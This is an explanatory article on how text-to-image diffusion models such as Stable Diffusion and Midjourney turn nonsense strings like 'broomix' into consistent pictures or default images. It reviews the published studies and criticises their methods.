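# Why text-to-image models treat arbitrary strings as styles, and whether style can be separated from content

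## How does a text-to-image model turn a string of characters into a picture?

A text-to-image model is a chain of neural networks that produces a picture from a line of text, called the prompt. DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion popularized the technique in 2022, and more recent models include FLUX, Qwen-Image and Z-Image. Developers train these models on very large collections of captioned images, and most people prompt them with ordinary descriptions, such as a pelican on a pier or a kitchen in the manner of Vermeer. But a model also produces a picture from a nonsense string, meaning one with no established meaning for human readers. A painter's name in a prompt sets the picture's style, while the rest of the prompt sets its subject. It is less clear whether a nonsense string can also set a style, or whether these models separate style from subject at all.

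Style here means what stays recognisable when the subject of a picture changes, and content means the objects, figures and scene the picture shows. These are working definitions, and both terms are disputed.

This section follows two prompts, "a pelican" and "a broomix", through a text-to-image model. Fraser (2026), in *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, built the word broomix from the parts br-, -oom- and -ix, checked that it was not in an English dictionary, and gave it to Stable Diffusion 1.5. That model is dated for this field at four years old, but its parts are separate and easy to follow. Newer designs mostly replace individual parts.

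### From characters to tokens

A network computes with a fixed list of units, so its designers have to decide what happens when a word is missing from the list. This problem first came up in machine translation, where systems had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words but real texts contained many others. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted byte-pair encoding, originally a data compression algorithm, to handle words outside the vocabulary.

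The procedure starts with a large body of text, split into single characters. A program finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often, joins it into a new unit, and counts again. In English text, "t" and "h" might merge early, and "th" and "e" soon after, making "the" one unit. The program stops when its list of units reaches a chosen size, and it records the merges in order. A tokeniser then splits any new string into characters and applies the same merges in the same order until none fits. The resulting units are called tokens. Common words become single tokens, and rare words are split into several. The single characters stay on the list, so even a string to which no merge applies becomes a sequence of known tokens.

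Some tokenisers go one level lower, to the bytes in which a computer stores text. A byte has only 256 possible values, and *ZeroCap* (2021), a paper on captioning images with a language model, notes that these can represent every word. They can also represent emoji and random keystrokes, so no string is out of vocabulary.

Where a tokeniser splits a word depends on its list of tokens. *Follow the Flow* (Kaplan, Toker and colleagues, 2025) shows "pelican" split into "pe", "lic" and "an" by the tokeniser of T5, a language model that serves as FLUX's main text encoder and finds its pieces by a related method. The tokeniser in *ZeroCap* splits "zebra" into "zeb" and "ra". CLIP, the encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5, has a list of 49,152 tokens, according to *The Market in the Model* (2026), and may well split both words differently. Fraser doesn't give a split for "broomix", but "broom" and "ix"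 would be plausible. In every case, the tokeniser outputs a short row of ID numbers, with nothing to mark one prompt as English and the other as invented.

### From tokens to vectors

The text encoder turns the row of ID numbers into vectors, which are lists of numbers that the image generator can compute with. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the row has 77 places, filled in order by a start token, the prompt's tokens, an end token and padding. For each ID, the encoder looks up a learned vector of 768 numbers, called the token's embedding. A transformer, a network whose layers pass information between positions, then revises these vectors so that each depends on others in the row.

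*DreamReader* (Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for inspecting such models, uses the resulting dimensions in its code, which are 77 by 768 numbers for the text and 4 by 64 by 64 for the image. The text table is the conditioning, the information that steers the image generator. It is the same size for "a pelican", "a broomix" and an empty prompt.

In CLIP, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. The end token follows the last word, so its vector can reflect the whole prompt, unlike vectors early in the row. Kaplan and colleagues found that CLIP concentrates most of a prompt's meaning in one such summary token. T5 passes information in both directions and spreads the meaning over more of the row.

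When the tokeniser splits an ordinary word into pieces, the text encoder can put the word back together and store it in the vector of one piece. Kaplan and colleagues encoded a full prompt, kept the vector of a single token, replaced all the others with vectors from a prompt made only of padding, and generated an image from the result. For "pelican", which is split into "pe", "lic" and "an", only the vector for "lic" produced a pelican. Across 3,891 nouns, names and adjectives, 89% of cases had at least one token whose vector was enough to produce the whole item, as judged by a vision-language model. This suggests that *The Market in the Model* makes too strong a claim when it says that words without a token of their own lose their specificity when the tokeniser breaks them up. The test used FLUX with T5, and the prompt set left out rare words and misspellings, so it is evidence about ordinary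 vocabulary only.

The same experiment shows that a token's vector can take on meaning from other words in the prompt. The vector for "pool" from "a pool by a table", used on its own, produced a billiard table, while the one from "a pool by a chair" produced a swimming pool. One item influenced the other in this way in about 11% of the pairs the team tested.

### How CLIP learned its vectors

CLIP consists of a text encoder and an image encoder, which its developers trained together on roughly 400 million image-caption pairs from the web. *Schrödinger's Bat* (2022) explains that this contrastive training compares every caption with every image in a batch of N pairs, then adjusts both encoders to raise the N similarities that belong to true pairs and lower the other N² − N. The similarity measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths.

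Training places the vector for a caption about pelicans near the vectors for photographs of pelicans, because this lowers the training error. The encoder has no way to return "no match", so a string that appeared in no caption still gets a vector, somewhere among those of captions that did appear.

CLIP's training compares only the end token's vector with images, as *The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter* (2023) explains, but Stable Diffusion passes the entire sequence of vectors to its image generator. Most of the vectors that steer a picture were therefore never compared directly with an image. The generator learned to use them during its own training on captioned images.

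### From seeded noise to an image

The image generator works on a compressed picture, called the latent. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, a separate network called the autoencoder shrinks an image of 512 by 512 pixels to the 4 by 64 by 64 numbers above, about a forty-eighth of the original amount, and can expand them back into an image. Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.0 shrinks height and width by a factor of 16, compared with 8 in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and compensates by storing 64 numbers at each position instead of 4 (*Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report*, 2026).

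Training consists of spoiling pictures and teaching the network to undo the damage. A program takes the latent of a training image, x, draws random noise ξ of the same size, and mixes them:

x_t = (1 − t)x + tξ

At t = 0 the mixture is the clean picture, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. This formula comes from the Qwen report; Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses a slightly different weighting. The network receives the mixture, the value of t and the caption's vectors. Older models predict the noise. Newer ones, trained by flow matching, predict the direction from the picture to the noise, which carries much the same information. Both learn to use the caption because it improves their predictions. For example, grey smudges are easier to interpret when the caption mentions a pelican.

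Generation runs this backwards from a picture that never existed. The program fills a latent with random noise, the network makes its prediction, and the program takes a small step towards the clean end. *Diff-Instruct with Diffused Reward* (2026) gives the step for Z-Image as

x_(t+Δt) = x_t + Δt · v(x_t, t, c)

where v is the predicted direction, c the conditioning and Δt the size of the step, which is negative in the notation used above because t falls from 1 to 0. After the last step the autoencoder expands the latent into pixels. The full version of Z-Image takes 50 steps and Qwen-Image-2.0 takes 40 in its report's comparison. Both have faster versions, trained to imitate the slow ones, that need 8 and 4.

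A pseudorandom number generator produces the random noise, and the seed is the number that starts it. The same seed, prompt and settings give the same picture, apart from small differences caused by hardware. Changing the seed gives a different pelican in a different pose. Researchers use this to separate the effect of a string from the effect of chance. Fraser, for instance, generated sixteen images for every string, always with seeds 1000 to 1015, so the images for "a broomix" and for each string it was compared with started from the same sixteen noise patterns.

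### Where the words enter the picture

The denoising network in Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a U-Net, which first reduces the latent to coarser and coarser grids and then builds it up again. At several of these resolutions it has cross-attention layers, and they are the route by which text reaches the image. Each region of the latent produces a query vector q. Each token vector produces a key k and a value v through multiplication with learned matrices. The layer then computes, for every token j,

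weight_j = exp(q·k_j / √d) / Σ_i exp(q·k_i / √d)

where d is the length of the vectors and the sum runs over all tokens i. The region receives the weighted average of the values,

output = weight_1 v_1 + weight_2 v_2 + … + weight_n v_n

and adds it to what it already contains. A token whose key matches the region's query closely gets a large weight.

Suppose the tokeniser had split the nonsense prompt into "a", "broom" and "ix", and a region in the middle of the canvas gave them weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The region would receive a blend of the three tokens' vectors in those proportions. (These numbers are invented, and they leave out the markers and padding, which also receive weights.) The arithmetic is the same for "a pelican". The weights always add up to one, so the layer returns a mixture of the vectors in the table, however poorly they match the region. This happens for every region,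 in every cross-attention layer and at every denoising step.

### Guidance

Left at that, pictures tend to follow the prompt rather loosely. Nearly all systems strengthen its effect with classifier-free guidance. At every step the network runs twice on the same noisy latent, once with the prompt's vectors and once with those of an empty prompt, and the program combines the two predictions:

e = e(no prompt) + w[e(prompt) − e(no prompt)]

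Here e(prompt) is the noise that the network predicts with the prompt, e(no prompt) is the noise it predicts without one, and w is the guidance scale, which the user can set. The program acts on the result, e. With w = 0 the prompt has no effect, and with w = 1 the result is e(prompt). Larger values move the result beyond e(prompt). For example, if the predicted noise for one entry of the latent is 0.20 without the prompt and 0.25 with it, then w = 7 gives 0.20 + 7 × 0.05 = 0.55, well outside the range of the two predictions. Fraser describes guidance as interpolation between them, which is true only up to w = 1, but the paper compares guidance scales from 5 to 11. The formula multiplies any difference the prompt makes, including the slight difference made by a weak prompt.

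The run without a prompt is useful only if the network has also been trained without prompts. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* lists an unconditional dropout of 0.1 in every phase of training, so one training example in ten comes without its condition.

### What newer generators changed

Recent models keep the general plan (tokens, vectors, seeded noise, denoising) but replace most of the components. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large is an intermediate design. According to *DiT-Reward* (2026), it runs the prompt through two CLIP encoders and T5-XXL, pads the CLIP vectors to T5's width and joins everything into one sequence. Later models tend to replace CLIP with a large language model or a vision-language model, which handles images as well as text. *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models* (2026) calls this the overarching shift among developers of such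 generators, and chose Qwen3-VL-8B after trying four encoders. *SeFi-Image* (2026) also uses Qwen3-VL, and joins the vectors from several of its layers.

The main argument for the change is that CLIP can learn only from text paired with pictures, while text-only collections are up to ten times larger, according to *Yuan-TecSwin* (2025). *Yuan-TecSwin* still used a multilingual CLIP, on the grounds that prompts are rarely long or complex and that an encoder trained on image-caption pairs suits a task made of such pairs. The best evidence for the change comes from Microsoft's *Lens* (2026), which trained four small generators on 130 million images with English captions, varying only the language encoder. The generators with stronger encoders learned faster and followed prompts better. They were also usable in languages such as Chinese and French, despite having no training captions in those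 languages, which is hard to explain unless the encoder already places translations near each other. The experiment did not include a CLIP encoder, so it shows that a better language model helps but does not directly compare language models with CLIP.

Newer models have also replaced the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, which cuts the latent into patches and treats each patch as a token. Most current designs put image and text tokens into a single sequence and use joint attention. *TIDE* (2026) describes how this works: separate matrices produce the queries, keys and values for text and image tokens, which are then joined so that every position can draw on every other. A U-Net uses the same vectors for broomix at every layer, but a joint-attention model revises them at each layer according to the state of the picture, as *Prompt Reinjection* (2026) explains. The drawback is that computation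 grows with the square of the combined sequence length, as *Generative Models* (2026) notes.

| Model | Text encoder | Denoising network | Described in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | two CLIP encoders and T5-XXL | transformer, 38 layers | *DiT-Reward* |
| Z-Image | Qwen3-4B | transformer, 30 layers, one shared stream | *Diff-Instruct with Diffused Reward* |
| Lens | GPT-OSS, vectors from four of its 24 layers | transformer, 48 blocks | *Lens* |
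| Qwen-Image-2.0 | Qwen3-VL | transformer with joint attention | *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* |

Joint attention is also more complicated than image regions looking up words. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, studied Qwen-Image, the predecessor of Qwen-Image-2.0. Its encoder is a chat model, so the software wraps each prompt in a chat template, and "An apple" reaches the generator as two content tokens and five template tokens. On average, 23% of the attention from image positions went to the template tokens and 2% to the content tokens. The rest went to other image positions, since joint attention weights sum to one across text and image together. Yet replacing the template tokens with those from a different prompt still produced an apple. They propose that information about the object passes from the content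 tokens to the image positions in the first layer and from the image positions to the template tokens in the next, and that later layers use this copy. A large attention weight is therefore poor evidence that a token brought the information in.

Before denoising starts, two more additions affect what a nonsense string can do. The first is that some models treat text in quotation marks separately. *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a tokeniser that splits quoted text into single characters to help the model spell words that should appear in the picture. As a result, "broomix" enters as different tokens depending on whether the prompt puts it in quotation marks. The second is a language model that rewrites the prompt. Qwen-Image-2.0 has a prompt enhancer that expands short requests into detailed descriptions, and *Lens* calls this kind of rewriting standard practice in modern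 systems. When it is switched on, the text encoder may receive a paragraph based on the language model's interpretation of "broomix".

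## How consistently does a meaningless string produce the same kind of picture?

Stable Diffusion 1.5 draws something for "a broomix", but sixteen seeds could give sixteen versions of one thing or sixteen unrelated pictures. People first argued about this in 2022, over a handful of examples from DALL·E 2 and similar systems, and counts of how often strings give consistent pictures came later. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, most random strings give a mixture of pictures, and a few give much the same picture every time.

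### The "hidden vocabulary" of DALL·E 2

When a prompt called for writing in the picture, OpenAI's DALL·E 2 often produced gibberish. In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, Daras and Dimakis (2022) claimed that this gibberish was not random, and that using it as a prompt often produced a sensible picture.

They could only send prompts and look at the results, so their method was simple. They asked for an image containing text about a known subject, read the letters off the image by eye, and used those letters as a new prompt. Their best-known example started from two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles. The subtitles included "Vicootes", which gave vegetables, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais", which gave birds. When they repeated the farmers prompt they got "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", which gave insects and other pests. A picture of two whales talking about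 food contained a line that they read as "Wa ch zod ahaakes rea.", and this gave seafood. (The reading took some judgement. On Daras and Dimakis' web page for the paper, the same line is "Wa ch zod rea.")

They also tried the strings inside longer prompts. A prompt in which the bird string was eating the insect string gave birds eating insects in some of the images. They then used the bird string as the subject of prompts that asked for different styles in ordinary words, such as a cartoon. These images always showed something that flies, though sometimes it was an insect.

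Daras and Dimakis reported that the insect string produced insects in about half of the images and mostly other animals in the rest. The bird string was much more consistent. Some gibberish produced random images when they typed it back in, and finding strings that worked took a lot of experimentation. "About half" is the only success rate in the paper, and they don't say how many images it is based on. *DALL·E 2's Emergent Vocabulary*, a news summary, noted that the paper had only a handful of quantitative results.

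The most important missing number is how many strings the researchers tried and dropped. A model that draws a clear picture for every string will sometimes match the original caption by luck, and someone who tries enough strings will find those matches.

### The replies

Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst, thought luck was the best explanation. Futurism's *Speak to Me* quotes him as allowing one alternative, "if you really press me", which was that "Apoploe vesrreaitais" looks like a binomial name, the two-part Latin name biologists give to a species.

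Bach (2022), a cognitive scientist, accepted that the string produced birds but disputed its link with the subtitles. He argued that DALL·E 2 pieced letters together too imprecisely to spell, so its "secret words" were random strings that differed every time. The paper had combined the claim that a gibberish string consistently gives the same kind of picture with the claim that the picture fits the caption the gibberish came from. Bach objected to the second claim, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" could keep producing birds even if he was entirely right.

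The blog AI Weirdness repeated the procedure with new prompts, then tried an unrelated string as a control. "Te at Ecnge", from a message in tea leaves, gave tea plantations, cups of tea and one stork, but text from another attempt with tea leaves gave energy drinks or plates of food. "Crammmuts" and "Hamarkys", from pictures of marshmallow cereal, gave only food. The control was "wltlttf", a garbled string from an old neural network that invented names for paint colours, which had no connection to DALL·E 2. Its pictures were just as crisp, so a clear picture is no evidence that a string means anything to the model. But they had less in common with each other than the pictures for "Hamarkys" did. They showed pinecones, a white pumpkin on a keyboard, two baby birds, sushi and several sandwiches.

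Consistent pictures can still mislead, because different strings may produce the same subject. Food also turned up for "Loclaque", which came from a picture of a robot talking about language, and for "cnlomeno", the label on a snail in a list of mammals, whose results also included the Taj Mahal and Notre-Dame. Because food appears for so many strings, a string that gives only food is weaker evidence than one like "Leotunqualon", which gave jellyfish and other sea invertebrates. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (Simonen, Kiviniemi and Oppenlaender, 2025) reported a stronger case in Midjourney, another generator, which gives closely similar "default images" for many unrelated prompts. A fair test therefore has to compare a string's pictures with each other and with the pictures for other strings.

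AI Weirdness judged consistency by eye for about a dozen strings, and called the experiments "anything but systematic". Its author guessed that the gibberish was not random. But Kotek (2023) tried two keyboard-smash prompts, mostly in Stable Diffusion XL, and described the results as "pretty random". Kotek showed only the first one or two images for each prompt, which guards against picking the best ones, but two images are too few to measure consistency.

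### Crungus and Loab

Two other cases from 2022 became much better known than any of these strings. Guy Kelly, a streamer and voice actor, typed the invented word "Crungus" into DALL·E Mini, a free generator later renamed Craiyon. TweakTown's *AI creates images of new horrifying demon* reported that he got a set of demonic figures and asked his Twitter followers to explain them. The figures were hairy, monstrous and plainly alike.

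According to Analytics Insight, relaying an interview in New Scientist, Kelly was trying to find made-up words that would give a clear image. The words that fail in such a search don't go viral, so Crungus shows that consistent nonsense words exist but is little evidence of how common they are.

It is also unclear how similar Crungus looks from one model to another. Fraser writes that the word produced a consistent creature across models and platforms, but cites nothing for this. In *Help me understand "Crungus" and "Loab"*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, one user ran "crungus, artstation" through Stable Diffusion and got creepy monsters, none of which looked like the published ones. ArtStation is a portfolio site with a lot of fantasy and game art, so the second word in that prompt may have made the images more monstrous. If this one anecdote is typical, different models draw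 a monster for "crungus" but not the same one.

In September 2022, the artist Steph Maj Swanson, who works as Supercomposite, published pictures of a woman called Loab. Smithsonian Magazine's *Who Is the Woman Haunting A.I.-Generated Art?* describes her as having red cheeks and dark, hollow eyes. Swanson had used negative prompt weights, which ask the generator for a picture as unlike the prompt as possible (a negative w in the guidance formula). For the opposite of "Brando", the generator produced a logo that read "DIGITA PNTICS". Swanson then asked for the opposite of that logo and got several pictures of the same woman, according to PC Gamer's *AI image generator births the horrific 'first cryptid of the latent space'*.

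Loab became famous mostly for what happened after that, when Swanson fed her picture back into the generator with other pictures and she kept reappearing, often in scenes of gore. In *Loab an AI horror story*, Read found the initial images only slightly creepy. The name came from lettering in one of the pictures, so nobody found her by typing "Loab". She is mainly evidence about image prompts, and that evidence is weak because Swanson has declined to say which generator produced her, so nobody else can rerun the experiment.

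### Counting 354 strings

Fraser's 2026 paper, the source of "broomix", contains a study that replaces these anecdotes with a count. It covers 354 strings in four groups.

The largest group is 200 invented words built from phonesthemes, which are groups of sounds that recur in words with related meanings, such as the gl- in "glow", "gleam" and "glitter". Fraser combined ten beginnings, ten middles and eight endings, kept strings of five to nine letters, and removed any that were in an English dictionary. Another 100 strings are random but pronounceable, such as "diwoz" and "babij", and 50 are unpronounceable runs of consonants, such as "nkblq". The last four are "mushroom", "fungus", "goblin" and "crungus", which Fraser treats as known words.

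Each string went into the prompt "a …" and through Stable Diffusion 1.5 sixteen times, which makes 5,664 images. CLIP's image encoder then turned every image into a vector. For each image, the program looked for its nearest neighbour, the image among all the others whose vector was most similar by cosine similarity. The score of a string S is

Purity@1(S) = (number of S's 16 images whose nearest neighbour also comes from S) / 16

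A score of 1 means that each of the string's pictures most closely matches another picture from the same string, and a score of 0 means that each most closely matches a picture from a different string.

| Group | Strings | Mean Purity@1 | Median | Strings scoring 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known words | 4 | 0.672 | 0.688 | 1 |
| Built from sound-symbolic clusters | 200 | 0.371 | 0.313 | 7 |
| Random, pronounceable | 100 | 0.209 | 0.063 | 2 |
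| Random, unpronounceable | 50 | 0.141 | 0.000 | 1 |

These numbers mean little without a chance level, which the paper doesn't give but which is easy to work out. Take any one image. There are 5,663 others, and 15 of them come from the same string. If the string made no difference and the nearest neighbour were a random pick, the probability of a match would be

15 / 5,663 ≈ 0.003

At that rate, about 15 of all 5,664 images would match. For the 100 random pronounceable strings, chance would match about 4 of 1,600 images, but the mean of 0.209 corresponds to 334. For the unpronounceable strings, chance would match 2 of 800 images, but 113 matched, so even a string of consonants has some effect on the picture.

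Most meaningless strings do not produce the same kind of picture very consistently. At least half of the random pronounceable strings had no more than one matching image out of sixteen, and more than half of the unpronounceable ones had none. One match in sixteen is 24 times the chance rate, because each image could match so many other strings in the pool, but the other fifteen images still look more like something else. The medians are more informative than the means here because the means come mostly from a minority of high-scoring strings. In the pronounceable group, the higher-scoring half must have supplied at least 284 of the 334 matches.

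If someone types a random string into Stable Diffusion 1.5, it will most likely produce pictures that nobody could tell belong together. A few strings are exceptions, and people who post strange prompts online are looking for those.

### What the score can miss

Fraser calls a score of 1.0 "perfect visual consistency", which is too strong. Purity@1 measures only whether each picture's closest match came from the same string. A string that produced eight pictures of spiders and eight of teapots could score 1.0, as long as no other string in the pool produced spiders or teapots. DALL·E 2's insect string, which produced half insects and half other animals, might have scored very high.

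A consistent string can also get a low score if another string produces the same kind of picture. Suppose forty strings all produced the same portrait of a woman. Each would be perfectly consistent, but most of its pictures' nearest neighbours would come from the other thirty-nine strings, so its score would be close to zero. Purity@1 therefore measures how recognisable a string's pictures are within this pool of 354.

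The known words show how much this can matter. The study gives no separate scores for "goblin", "fungus" and "crungus", but only one set of values fits the group's mean, median and standard deviation: 16, 14, 8 and 5 matches out of 16. "Mushroom" has the 16. "Crungus" can account for only one of the other three, so at least one ordinary English word matched itself in half of its pictures or fewer. The most likely one is "fungus", because a picture of a fungus may well have a mushroom as its nearest neighbour. "Crungus", the most famous consistent nonsense word, matched itself in at most 14 of its 16 pictures.

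Using the same sixteen seeds for every string makes the groups easier to compare, since every string started from the same noise, but it complicates the chance level. If a string had no influence on the picture, its image from seed 1000 would look nearly identical to the seed-1000 images of other weak strings. Its nearest neighbour would be one of those, so it would score 0, below the chance level of 0.003. The shared seeds therefore make consistency harder to detect, and the random strings scored above chance anyway. With fresh seeds for each string, the weaker strings might have scored somewhat higher. The study also ran everything at default settings, so it doesn't show how much the scores depend on guidance.

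A bigger worry is that the study measures similarity with CLIP's image encoder, the counterpart of the text encoder that guides the image generation. The two encoders may miss the same things, and the features that most affect CLIP's scores may not be the ones a person would notice. CLIP is known to give a lot of weight to writing in an image. In an example from OpenAI that AI Weirdness reproduces, CLIP identified an apple as a Granny Smith with 85.6% confidence, but as an iPod with 99.7% confidence after someone stuck a note reading "iPod" on it. Image generators often put garbled versions of the prompt into the picture. If Stable Diffusion did this with some of the nonsense strings, CLIP could have matched pictures on their lettering when they otherwise had little in common. The study did not have people judge the images blind, and Fraser agrees that human evaluation would strengthen the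 results.

### Do built words do better than random ones?

The study's main claim is that words built from sound-symbolic clusters scored higher than random pronounceable strings, averaging 0.371 against 0.209. The gap is about half a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.55) and would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.00001). The medians are even further apart, at five matches out of sixteen for the sound-symbolic words and one for the random strings.

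The cause is harder to establish. Fraser says that the clusters are the only systematic difference between the two groups, but there are at least two others. The random strings have three to five letters, while the built words have five to nine. Many of the built words also contain a whole English word. The dictionary check removed a string only if the entire string was a word, so "sloth" would have been removed but "slothoid" could stay. Of the hundred possible combinations of a beginning and a middle, roughly a quarter are English words, including "skunk", "broth", "slash", "sludge" and "gloom". A model could draw consistent pictures for a string beginning with "skunk" without associating anything with the sound of sk-, so a comparison that includes such strings can't show that sound symbolism is the cause.

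The same problem affects the list of best strings. Seven of the built words scored 1.0, but Fraser checked whether an existing meaning could explain each word's pictures and excluded four. "Skogum" produced pictures of forests, and "skog" is Swedish for forest. "Drudgea" produced news imagery, which the paper traces to the Drudge Report, a news website. Fraser excluded "groomus" and "crashor" because they contain the complete English words "groom" and "crash".

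The other three counted as genuine inventions. "Snudgeoid" produced humanoid robots, "crashax" produced dune buggies, and "broomix" produced a cartoon character in the style of Franco-Belgian comics. But "crashax" contains "crash" just as "crashor" does, and "broomix" contains "broom" just as "groomus" contains "groom". A consistent rule would have excluded both and left only "snudgeoid". The explanation for "broomix" is also shaky. The paper credits the ending -ix, as in Asterix, and calls it arguably the strongest cluster in the dataset, but words ending in -ix had the lowest average of all eight endings, at 0.295. The exclusions don't affect the group averages, because they applied only to the list of perfect scores.

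The random strings raise a similar issue, because the two that scored 1.0 are real words. "Gopis" are the milkmaids devoted to Krishna, a common subject in South Asian art, and "Coxen" is part of the name of an Australian parrot. Short pronounceable strings are often surnames or place names, and they may have appeared in the multilingual captions the model was trained on. Some of the consistency in this group therefore comes from strings that already had a meaning.

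Perhaps the most interesting string in the study is "wtxmtb", an unpronounceable run of consonants that scored 1.0. The paper dismisses it as a probable quirk of the tokeniser, adding that one spurious hit is to be expected among 50 strings at a rate of 2%. But the 2% is this one hit divided by 50, so the argument is circular. Sixteen matches out of sixteen can't plausibly be an accident of the measurement when chance gives 0.003 per image. Something about "wtxmtb" strongly affects the picture, and it is the clearest example in the data of a meaningless string with a repeatable result. The paper doesn't describe what the pictures showed.

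The paper also reports that pronounceable strings did not differ significantly from unpronounceable ones (p = 0.158), and concludes that being pronounceable doesn't help by itself. The data are too limited to support that conclusion. The 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the published means and standard deviations, runs from about −0.02 to 0.16, so the difference could be as large as the gap between built words and random ones.

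### Other models

All these numbers come from one author and one old model. Fraser lists tests on other generators as pending and says that newer systems with other text encoders may not share the effect. The language models that have replaced CLIP in many newer systems might recognise more of the strings, as surnames or as Swedish words, which would make the pictures more consistent. Or they might treat "diwoz" as noise, leaving the generator to produce its default images.

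The available evidence from later systems is informal. Kotek's two keyboard smashes on Stable Diffusion XL gave no consistent results. *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, a short post from the database company Weaviate, reports that the original trick also worked on DALL·E 3, where "cagama gur gerano" gave a fantasy creature. The post doesn't count successes and failures or include a control like "wltlttf". It also doesn't address whether a language model had rewritten the prompt before the image generator received it, in which case the rewriting could have caused the consistency.

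## When does the repeated look come from the model and not from the string?

A string may give similar pictures every time because the model associates something with it. It may also carry so little information for the model that the model produces its default pictures, which hundreds of other strings would also produce. Testing a single string can't show which is happening. Simonen and colleagues, who introduced the term "default images", mention the prompt "modernika" in Midjourney. Its picture could easily pass for a fantasy character called Modernika, but unrelated prompts produced similar pictures.

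### How a weak prompt lets the model's habits through

In the guidance formula, a prompt acts only through the difference between the network's predictions with and without it. If a string hardly affects the prediction, this difference is close to zero, and the result stays close to the prediction without a prompt at every step. The picture then depends on the seed and on what the model learned about pictures in general. Two such strings produce matching pictures at any shared seed, but a new seed could give both a very different picture, because a model trained on millions of images can produce many kinds of pictures without a prompt.

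A picture that returns across seeds needs a further explanation. The model's range without a prompt may already be narrow. Or d may not be zero but be much the same for many unfamiliar strings, so that guidance enlarges the shared part and pushes them all towards the same picture. This reasoning is based on the formula and may not apply to Midjourney, whose internals are secret. Simonen and colleagues offer a looser version, comparing known concepts to mountains in a landscape and saying that unfamiliar prompts land on the plains between them.

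### Ten pictures from 130 prompts

For their manual study, Simonen and colleagues wrote prompts that a user might type but Midjourney probably could not interpret. They looked each one up in a search tool for 5.8 billion image-caption pairs from the web and preferred prompts that were rare or absent in that data.

| Category | Prompts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rare or invented names | 20 | Shelan Creswell, Droak Fedril |
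| Altered words | 20 | Greagoft, Shuttastfr |
| Web addresses | 20 | www.quora.com |
| Finnish and Tagalog words | 40 | hevonen (horse), gubat (forest) |
| Glitch tokens, known for odd effects in language models | 10 | rawdownload |
| Syllables and abbreviations | 20 | bcd, jfdsk |

They ran each prompt once in Midjourney 6.1, which returns four images at a time, and got 520 images. They set artistic flair and randomness to zero and always used the seed 123456. Two of the researchers then sorted the images by eye and found ten pictures that recurred across different prompts. They called one of them "Lady-Birdhead", a portrait of a woman with a bird in place of a hat. Women, birds, clouds, trees and flowers were common in the other nine too, often merged into one creature.

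The researchers also tried random character strings, such as "aölkjnewjbtn", along with emojis and misheard lyrics. These often triggered default images, but the team left them out of the main analysis because people don't type them to get a meaningful picture. The paper therefore gives no rate for nonsense strings. But the exclusion was not very strict, since the abbreviations category includes "Jfdsk", "fkeriw" and "tkrafl", which look like keyboard smashes.

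Some of the categories are weaker tests than they appear. All twenty altered words begin with either "Grea" or "Shutta", so similar pictures within that group could come from a shared token. Web captions used for training surely include the names Facebook and YouTube. If their addresses give default images, the likelier reason is that the names don't suggest any particular scene. A default image therefore doesn't show that the string was missing from the training data.

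### What altered the default images

The team followed this up with small tests, which they judged by eye. When they kept the prompt and changed the seed, they got different default images that shared some motifs, and they write that "one might not associate these images with each other". They conclude that the best way to produce default images is to fix the seed. In the caption under their example images, however, they describe default images as consistent across seeds. The main text is probably more reliable, because it agrees with what they found later in a much larger collection.

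If seeds matter this much, seed 123456 may have had a large effect on the ten recurring pictures. But the prompts must have had an effect too. Midjourney presumably derives four noise patterns from a seed, one for each image, so if the prompts had contributed nothing, all 130 would have given the same four pictures.

The prompt "kinkku", Finnish for ham, triggered a default image. Adding "in the style of cubism" or "oil on canvas" changed the look but not the motif, so by this reference's working definitions, the default was mostly content. A prompt that already has its own look should be harder to restyle.

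When the researchers put an unfamiliar term into a longer prompt, Midjourney mostly drew the words it recognised in the rest instead of a default image. Two unfamiliar prompts joined together still reliably produced default images, but a combination of all twenty from one category rarely did. It isn't clear why, but a set of twenty Finnish nouns may include a few that the model partly recognises, or the length of the prompt may have pushed the model towards some other recurring image.

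Versions 6.0 and 6.1 gave very similar default images for the same prompt. Versions 5.1 and 5.2 gave more surreal or abstract images, but these still had floating objects and portraits merged with plants or animals. Since the prompt didn't change, this is good evidence that the picture comes from the model.

### Looking for default images in 757,728 pictures

Simonen and colleagues then looked for the same thing in prompts people had typed. They downloaded prompts and images from four Midjourney channels on Discord, removed duplicates, and kept prompts of up to 25 characters. This left 189,432 prompts from July 2022 to March 2025, with four images each. The 757,728 images came from Midjourney versions 1 to 6.1.

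A program turned the images into CLIP vectors and grouped those that were very close together, handling each major version separately. Many of the groups were unremarkable, such as dragons from prompts about dragons. To remove those, the team computed for each group

L = max over all words w of (prompts that contain w) / (prompts in the group)

and dropped the group if L was 0.5 or more. They also dropped groups whose prompts were too close in meaning according to a language model, with an average similarity above 0.3. After that, 4,715 groups remained, with 36,243 images between them. The median group had five images and the largest had 100.

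That is 4.78% of the images (the paper prints 4.84%), and the researchers warn against reading it as the overall rate of default images on Midjourney. They chose the thresholds after inspecting more than a hundred clusterings, and longer prompts would presumably give fewer default images. Some of the groups may also be false positives. The language model they used was trained mainly on English, but fewer than half of the prompts were in English by the paper's count. Pictures of a cat from "cat", "gatto" and "pisică" might therefore pass both filters, even though each picture matches its prompt.

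None of the ten pictures from the manual study appeared in this collection. Simonen and colleagues expected this, because most Discord users get a random seed. Similar themes did recur, including portraits, intricate cityscapes and floating islands, and apparently the same person appeared in picture after picture. So the model does seem to repeat some themes even when the seed changes, but the resemblance is looser than among the near-identical pictures that a fixed seed produced.

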